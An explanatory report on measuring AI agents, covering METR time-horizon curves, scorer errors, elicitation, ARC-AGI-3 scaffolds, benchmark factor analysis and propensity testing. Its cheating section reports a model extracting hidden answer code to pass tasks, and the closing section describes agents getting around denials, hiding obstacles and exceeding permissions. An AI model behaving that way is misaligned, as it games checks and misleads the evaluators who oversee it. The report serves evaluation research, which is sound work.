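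METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take contractors who are new to the project. Someone who already knows the codebase would often finish sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### A worked example

On its original suite of 170 tasks, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon on that suite was 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve. The ratio 289/27 is 10.7, so

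β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.58

On this curve, the model would complete about 71% of tasks that take a person one hour, since σ(0.58 × ln(289/60)) = σ(0.92). It would complete about 33% of tasks that take a person 16 hours (960 minutes), or two working days, since σ(0.58 × ln(289/960)) = σ(−0.70).

This decline is very gradual. People who rely on agents may care more about the 27-minute figure than the 289-minute one, since a developer who wants to leave an agent unattended needs it to succeed far more than half the time. Someone worried about misuse might consider even a 33% success rate high, because an attacker can often try again.

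### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose that a task consists of many small steps, that failing any step fails the task, and that the chance of failing is the same for every minute of human working time. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

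p = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't simply do two in a row and complete a 16-hour one.

The model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

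If the chance of failure were constant, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289, or about 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR's curve gives. METR later corrected a fitting error that had lowered 80% horizons, so part of this gap may be artificial. But the corrected figures for Opus 4.6 also show a gap. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, so a constant chance of failure would give an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, but the measured figure was roughly 70 minutes.

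Hamilton (2026) used METR's data to fit a Weibull curve, which lets the chance of failure change as the task goes on:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this is Ord's model, in which the chance of failing in the next minute stays constant. When k is below 1, that chance falls as the agent gets further into the task. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

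The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. METR's curve also uses the 27-minute figure, and the Weibull curve uses k = 0.6, which Ord gives as typical of agents.

| Task length | METR's curve | Constant chance of failure | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% | 76% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% | 24% |

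A falling failure rate might mean that agents notice and repair their mistakes, but it could also arise because some tasks are easier per minute than others, a possibility Ord had pointed out. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the hard tasks account for most early failures, and the longer tasks that agents still complete are disproportionately easy. The average rate then falls even if no agent ever recovers from an error. In the GPT-5 results, a third of similar-length tasks were always solved and a third were never solved, which suggests that tasks do differ this much. The human figure has the same problem because it pools people of different ability.

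The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted about equally well, each doing better for seven models. The two nearly agree between 20% and 80% success, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

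### The trend and the latest values

METR replaced its original suite in January 2026 with one of 228 tasks. These are some of the 50% horizons it published then:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
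| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024.

Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. Testing the same models on the new suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

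The error that METR corrected in March 2026 also affected these values. METR's fitting procedure had included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. According to a review of the method by METR (2026), the correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The same review lists a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and notes that confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in either direction.

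In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but considered none of the results robust, for reasons given below.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so most of the lengths are estimates. METR's review found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take 4.

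Length estimates for the longest tasks are also more likely to be too high than too low, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR's review suggests that correcting for noise in task lengths could lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers this correction very uncertain.

METR can estimate an agent's 50% horizon only if the agent fails some tasks. If it passed every task in the suite, a curve with a longer horizon would always fit the results better, so there would be no best estimate. An agent that fails only a few long tasks comes close to this case, so its results on short tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the estimate.

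METR's review shows that if Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12, even though its record would have been better. Agents sometimes fail at very easy tasks, and a steep curve gives such failures almost no probability. A failure where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood, the measure of fit, by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure at 50%. The best-fitting curve is therefore shallower, so it also declines slowly at long task lengths. Without the easy-task failures, the curve can be steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon and lengthens the 80% one.

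A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks of a kind that the model does particularly well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised solutions, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks.

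AISI has reached the same limit with its cyber tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens so that models can be compared, and says that without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and to time. METR also requires that a long task can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A suitable long task might involve debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

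### Cheating

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

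| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a problem. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and if the model tends to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise solve, the remaining tasks will overstate its ability. Counting them as successes measures whether the model can get the scorer to accept its work, which is worth knowing but is a different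 ability from completing the task as intended.

The score here depends on how the model tends to behave, although it is meant to measure what the model can do. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could therefore test the same weights on the same tasks and report different time horizons because one had forbidden a shortcut more clearly.

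### When the scorer is wrong

A scorer can give the wrong result even when the agent hasn't cheated. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, illustrates two such errors. If a task asks for the shortest walking route between several places, a scorer that checks only the places along the route will accept a driving route. A scorer that compares text exactly might also reject a correct answer because of a harmless difference in formatting.

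Both kinds of error make strong and weak models look more alike. If 10% of tasks reject every correct solution, no agent can score above 90%, and the best models lose the most points. If 10% instead accept almost any solution, weak models gain the most.

Broken tasks further distort a time horizon. If a short task rejects a correct answer, METR's procedure counts the result as a strong model failing a trivial task, which makes the curve shallower. When METR revised its suite, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53 others. METR says these tasks generally had a confusing description, an easy way to cheat or a scoring error.

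Sometimes the scorer correctly records a failure that has little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) mentions a smartphone agent that can identify the right element on the screen and still fail because it gets the position slightly wrong. It would score zero, the same as an agent that didn't know which button to press.

### Full and partial credit

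The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a written policy, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, recover personal details from an old report, and react to a new email that arrives while it works. The scorer checks the final state of the computer against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task.

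The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed every checkpoint in 20.6% of tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit. If the fully completed tasks contributed 20.6 percentage points of that credit, the other tasks earned about 43% on average. So most runs fell well short of completion, and only some missed by a single detail.

Completion rates and partial-credit scores can rank models differently. When each model could take several actions at a time, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on partial credit, with 49.5% compared with 48.9%.

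Someone who wants to delegate work to an agent should look at full completions, because an expense claim with the wrong amount isn't half as useful as a correct one. Partial credit is also useful for early warning of a dangerous ability, because it can rise for a long time before the first full completion, as it did on AISI's network.

*OSWorld 2.0* also reports that agents seldom failed at clicking or coding. More often they forgot a constraint, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check their work. All models spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. An agent can earn a lot of partial credit with these habits, but a single uncorrected mistake is enough to prevent completion. (The project audits harmful side effects separately, so an agent can complete a task and still do damage.)

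Success falls with task length here too, but at much shorter lengths than in METR's results. On tasks under 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24%. On tasks over 163 minutes, every model tested completed none. Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.7, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The projects chose their tasks differently, and OSWorld 2.0 was deliberately designed to include complications that earlier tests had left out. Still, a horizon measured on one kind of work clearly can't be applied to another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons.

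### Drawing out a model's best performance

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to perform as well as it can. It matters most in safety tests, where a tester who misses an ability may conclude that a model needs no further safeguards.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much simple methods can add to performance. They gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual budget, on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The scaffold summarised long contexts, and the models could reconsider and resubmit their answers up to 999 times. The analysis also included AISI's results on two sets of cyber tasks.

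Larger budgets helped substantially on cyber tasks, difficult mathematics, an exam of expert knowledge and command-line work. Resubmission helped on all five main sets. Newer models usually scored higher when the budget was large, because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

A fixed budget can therefore understate newer models more than older ones, and make progress look slower than it is. For example, GPT-5.5 passed five of the six longest cyber tasks on every attempt under AISI's token cap, and passed all six on every attempt without it.

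Testers can also give a model too much help. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each submission whether it was correct, and ended the attempt at the first correct answer. This feedback is realistic for repairing `auth.ts`, where the agent can run the tests itself, but less so for a medical question, where nobody supplies the right answer in advance. Repeated attempts raise scores even if the model learns nothing from them. A model with an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

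The scaffold also matters, though its effect on METR's horizons has been fairly small. METR ran five models on its original tasks with both its old software and its new one. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with the old and 164 with the new. These differences are well within the confidence intervals. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, so some models seem more sensitive to the scaffold than others.

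Tests establish only a lower limit on what a model can do, however much effort testers make. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can draw out. A well-funded user who builds a scaffold for one task might get the model to do more.

### Checking and reporting a test

Test designers can find many of these faults before they publish. For OSWorld 2.0, a coding agent first writes automatic checks for each scorer. Two people then independently do the whole task to confirm that the instructions are sufficient and the checkpoints cover the main work. Finally, several strong agents attempt the task, and the designers read the records for unexpected solutions. They look separately for ways to earn credit without doing the work and for correct solutions that lose credit. A language model judges what ordinary software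 can't, such as whether an email suits its context, but these judgements make up only about 12% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any task.

After the test, software and people check the runs for signs of cheating, and several reviewers examine the suspicious ones before METR calculates a horizon. METR also adjusts its scaffold on different tasks from the ones it scores, because a scaffold tuned to the test tasks could overstate how well the model would do on new ones.

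McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of performance against computing budget instead of a single number. They also ask testers to state their rules on resubmission and feedback, and to compare generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. These practices don't show whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

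### When a trend survives bad measurements

A common reply to these criticisms is that flawed scores can still show a trend. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors takes roughly this position in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026). The note acknowledges that many people overstate the precision of the measurements but maintains that the core results stand.

The reply is sound if the flaw affects all models about equally. If every task length in METR's suite were twice the true value, every horizon would also be doubled, and the doubling time would be the same. Errors that vary from model to model have less effect on the doubling time when it is measured over a long period. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half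 as long, there would have been 5.5 doublings, or one every 5.8 months.

A factor-of-two error would be serious over a short period. Between two models released four months apart, it could hide a doubling of the time horizon or show one that never happened. The measurements are therefore much better evidence that horizons have grown enormously since 2023 than they are for any ranking of this year's models.

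AISI's cyber results also show clear growth, but the rate is less certain. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. Three months later, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. From METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. The two sets of tasks have different human baselines and both show rapid growth, but both consist of well-defined technical work and may share some faults.

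Trends in test results become unreliable when a flaw in the test has a larger effect on more capable models. A fixed token budget limits newer models more than older ones, which makes growth look slower. Undetected cheating makes growth look faster if newer models cheat more often. When models pass nearly every task, the suite can no longer show whether growth has slowed, continued or accelerated.

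A trend is also weak evidence about any particular model. METR concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. That inference is reasonable for an ordinary new model but would fail for one that had departed from the trend, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already had on AISI's cyber tasks.

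## Whether agentic ability separates from other abilities in test results

Agents might be completing longer tasks every year because models are improving at everything, or because developers are improving a distinct ability to act. In a static test, the model gets all the information at once and gives an answer, while in an interactive test it has to act and respond to the results. If acting is a separate ability, static test scores should be poor predictors of interactive test scores.

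Two models that do equally well on static tests but consistently differ on several interactive ones would be evidence that agentic ability is separate from other abilities. Low scores on interactive tests would not be enough, because those tests may just be harder. Suppose four models score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a static test, and 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% on an interactive one. Each model's static score still predicts its interactive score, so a single ability could explain both.

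### From puzzles to unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI tests allow a fairly close comparison because the same organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, built static and interactive versions from similar materials. Each task in ARC-AGI-2, a static version released in March 2025, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the prompt contains everything it needs to do so.

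The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, described in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with games. At each turn, the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. It receives no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning, only a prompt stating that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to explore to work out how the game behaves and what ends a level, then plan how to complete it.

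The two tests also score models differently. ARC-AGI-2 counts correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes, a, with a human baseline, h, and gives each completed level a score of

(h/a)²

with h/a capped at 1.15. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and later levels count for more. A score of 25% could therefore come from finishing everything slowly or from finishing only the early levels efficiently.

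This strict formula doesn't explain the lowest scores. The foundation stops a model after it uses five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would score about 4%. A model that scores 0.5% must be failing to finish most levels.

The claim that humans can solve every game means that at least two of ten testers completed each one on their first attempt, which was the foundation's requirement for including it. A typical person would not necessarily complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

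### Six months of scores

These are the scores on the two tests during 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 scores all come from the foundation's standard scaffold and its semi-private games, which it keeps off the web.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best scores in February (ARC-AGI-2) and March (ARC-AGI-3) | 84.6% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Over 90% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 88.3% | 30.2% |
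| GPT-6 Astra, September | 95.0% | 62.7% |

The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table. The Opus 5 figures, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), use the same reasoning setting for both tests. The launch score depends slightly on the human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a best score of 0.37%, from a version of the paper that used the second-best of ten players as the baseline. The April revision uses roughly the median successful player and reports 0.50%.

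The table appears at first to be good evidence that agentic ability is separate from other abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored about 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

The rates of improvement also differ, even allowing for gains being harder near 100%. Suppose a single ability determined both scores through the S-shaped curve used in psychological testing, with the same slope for each test. The improvement that raised ARC-AGI-2 from 84.6% to 95.0% would then have raised ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to only about 1.7%. This comparison is rough because an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a success rate, but the difference is too large for the ceiling alone to explain. ARC-AGI-3 scores may rise much more steeply with the same ability, or something else may have improved.

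### One model with two scaffolds

One change was in what the scaffold let the model remember. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

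OpenAI then ran the model in a setup that kept its private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old context instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have no long history to lose, so part of the gap between the model's scores on the two tests came from how the scaffold handled memory.

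The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold works the same way for every provider, and the model must select what to record in the notes it carries forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning and compact long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
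|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did with maximum effort in the standard scaffold. The bottom row also suggests that keeping private reasoning doesn't fully explain the gain. If the model does little private reasoning at that setting, there is little to preserve, so most of the 61 points probably come from keeping a better record of the conversation.

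The weights were the same in both columns and the adapter contains no strategy for the games, so Astra must have been able to work out the rules and plan from its weights and observations, as long as the scaffold kept what it had learned. But finishing a game depends on the whole system. A model that forgets its discoveries can't finish, and better notes could partly make up for a scaffold that keeps less. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the abilities the new test would require, so a low score with the standard scaffold may correctly show that a model is poor at choosing what to write down.

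A scaffold can also contribute strategy. In early tests, a Duke University scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its builders had worked from a small set of public games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, objects to scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. By that standard, the Duke result reflects the designers' knowledge of the games more than the model's ability, while the adapter result is fair evidence about Astra.

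Other scaffolds are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They report scores of 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, report 99.95% for Opus 5 with ordinary file and shell tools. ARC Prize hasn't verified these results, and they come from the public games, which are easier and which the scaffold designers could study. Zeng and colleagues also reran low-scoring games with another model or setting and kept the better score.

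The scaffold effect weakens the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the official test used an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's interface already had. The popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% is also unfair because the scores come from different scaffolds, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

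The difference is still large in a fairer comparison, with Sol's reasoning retained and its context compacted. Sol then scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored over 96% on the harder semi-private ones at every reasoning setting. Their ARC-AGI-2 scores differed by at most about five points. Better memory doesn't explain the difference in game scores, but a more general improvement still could, if ARC-AGI-2 was too easy to detect it.

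### A new test or a separate ability?

Models might have done badly on ARC-AGI-3 mainly because it was new. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1, a static predecessor, also stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. Near-zero scores at launch are therefore not a sign that a test measures an interactive ability.

Scores on the older tests may also be too high. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on many similar puzzles, intentionally or not. In one run of ARC-AGI-2, a Gemini 3 model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. If a model has practised thousands of similar puzzles, an 85% score overstates how well it can infer new rules. Comparing that score with one on an unfamiliar game then exaggerates the difference between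 static and interactive ability.

Practice could similarly explain some of the later rise on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public and hasn't explained the improvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says these results are consistent with training on games of the same type, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

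ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones, so Opus 5's lead is unlikely to come from memorising particular games. It could still come from practice at exploring simple grid games in general. ARC Prize attributes the lead to stronger logical reasoning, but targeted practice could have produced some of that reasoning.

The way models play suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in understanding the games. Once a model understands the mechanics, it generally acts about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC-AGI-3 therefore looks more like a harder test of inferring a rule, in which the model also has to collect its own examples, than a test of carrying out plans.

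Novelty and practice could explain much of the gap between scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and the published results can't distinguish their effects from those of a separate ability to act. A cleaner experiment would give a model someone else's record of exploring a game and ask it for the rules. If the model did well with the record but badly when it had to explore for itself, the games' unfamiliarity could not explain the difference.

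### Looking for common factors

Two tests are too few to show whether interactive abilities correlate with one another, so researchers also analyse many tests at once, often with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

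Here is an invented example with two tests:

| Model | Static test | Interactive test | Average | Static minus interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 | +20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 | −20 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 | +20 |

Each test has an average of 50, and the squared distances of all eight scores from 50 add up to 4,000. If we replace each model's two scores with their average, which is 20 points from 50 for every model, the squared distances add up to 8 × 20² = 3,200. The first component, general performance, therefore accounts for 80% of the variation, and the difference between the two scores accounts for the other 20%.

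C and D have the same score on the first component, but C is the better choice for someone who needs an agent. So systems can differ in agentic ability even when the general component is large. With only two tests, though, the difference could be due to a quirk of one test. The evidence would be stronger if several interactive tests shifted together and the component reflecting that shift were larger than those in random data of the same size.

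### Predicting agents from ordinary tests

The best early evidence against separation comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They analysed 77 base models on eight static tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and languages. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%.

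All eight tests were static, so this analysis could not have found an agentic component. The more relevant result came from models trained to follow instructions. Ruan and colleagues summarised each model's static scores as three components, S, and fitted

agent score ≈ h × σ(β·S + α)

where β gives a weight to each component, α shifts the curve and h sets its maximum. They fitted it to the weaker models, then predicted the top 10% on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, and a test of writing short programs had a large weight in both.

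The top 10% of models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. These models were also far stronger than most of the others, and a general measure of quality can predict such large differences even if it misses smaller ones. The result shows that agent performance in early 2024 largely followed general ability, but it is weak evidence about current models, which developers often train directly on interactive tasks.

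### A second component linked to agents

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI included interactive tests in a similar analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component had positive weights on the main tests and accounted for about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant compared with random data. Its largest positive weights were on office work, computer use and a factory-building game, and it had negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics.

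Five Claude models scored highest on this component, and five OpenAI models, including GPT-5, scored lowest. Epoch AI therefore called it "Claudiness" and suggested that it reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

This could mean that the component reflects a company's priorities rather than a separate ability, though both could be true. If Anthropic could improve its models at office and computer tasks without making them exceptional at advanced mathematics, then training can at least partly separate those abilities. The division isn't simply between static and interactive tests, because SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, had one of the larger weights on the general component but not on this one.

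Later work again finds a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every test had a correlation above 0.76 with this factor, but a correlation of 0.76 means that a test shares only 58% of its variation with the factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports a first component that explains 90% of the variation across five static tests and a second that explains 7%. He also finds almost no correlation between one test of programming and one of expert knowledge, so scores can separate even between two static tests.

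Correlations between pairs of tests suggest something similar. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. If two static and two interactive tests had a correlation of 0.79 within each type and 0.68 across types, the general component would account for (1 + 0.79 + 2 × 0.68)/4, or 79%, of the variation. The contrast between static and interactive tests would account for (1 + 0.79 − 2 × 0.68)/4, or 11%.

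The general factor may also partly reflect when models were released. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between tests that cover a long period, including METR's time horizons. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at both trivia and software repair, even if the two skills are unrelated. To find out whether the skills separate, researchers would need to compare models of similar age and general strength, and few such models have results on enough tests.

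Even a strong correlation between agentic and other test scores among models of the same age could have two explanations. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves performance everywhere, with a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The difference matters for forecasting because in the contingent world a developer could stop training for agentic tasks and still improve its models' other abilities.

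### Interactive tests that disagree

A model can also do well on one interactive test and badly on another, which counts against a single agentic ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks but scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test launched in March 2026. Both tests involve many dependent steps, but METR's tasks come with instructions and use familiar tools, whereas ARC-AGI-3's games had no instructions and the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning. So the low score can't mean that Opus 4.6 was generally unable to act over many steps.

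In a robotics test from November 2026, models' performance varied between tasks within a single interactive set. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine earned full marks for steering it through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, scored 46.1 out of 100 overall, slightly below Claude Opus 5.5. The robot's hands and the separate software that keeps it balanced may account for some of these failures.

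## Testing for actions nobody authorised

An agent that can take over a simulated company network might never attack a real one unless someone told it to. Capability tests can't show whether it would, because the testers assign the attack and count how many steps the agent completes. In a propensity test, the testers assume the agent has the ability, give it an opportunity to do harm, and record how often it does so, either at a user's request or without anyone asking.

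Testers can prompt an agent as forcefully as they like in a capability test, because success under any prompt shows that it can do the task. Forceful prompting would distort a propensity test by changing the tendency they want to measure, so the test situation has to resemble the one they are worried about.

Low rates of harm are also hard to measure. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 1 run out of 500. A test of 100 runs would find no violations 82% of the time, but 100,000 runs in ordinary use would include about 200. Observing 100 runs without a violation rules out only rates above roughly 3%.

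### From harmful requests to unrequested actions

Early tests mostly checked whether agents would carry out harmful requests. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, along with simulated tools to carry them out. The score measured whether a model completed the steps as well as whether it refused, so a model that agreed to help but failed scored lower than one that finished the task. Leading models of the time complied with many of the requests even when the user did not try to get around their training.

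A test like this puts the harmful goal in the prompt, so it shows little about what an agent does when a missing permission blocks it in the middle of a legitimate job. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which describes tests of its GPT-6.2 models, mostly covers such cases. The tests check whether an agent gets around an explicit denial, hides an obstacle from the user, exceeds its permissions in realistic work, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents.

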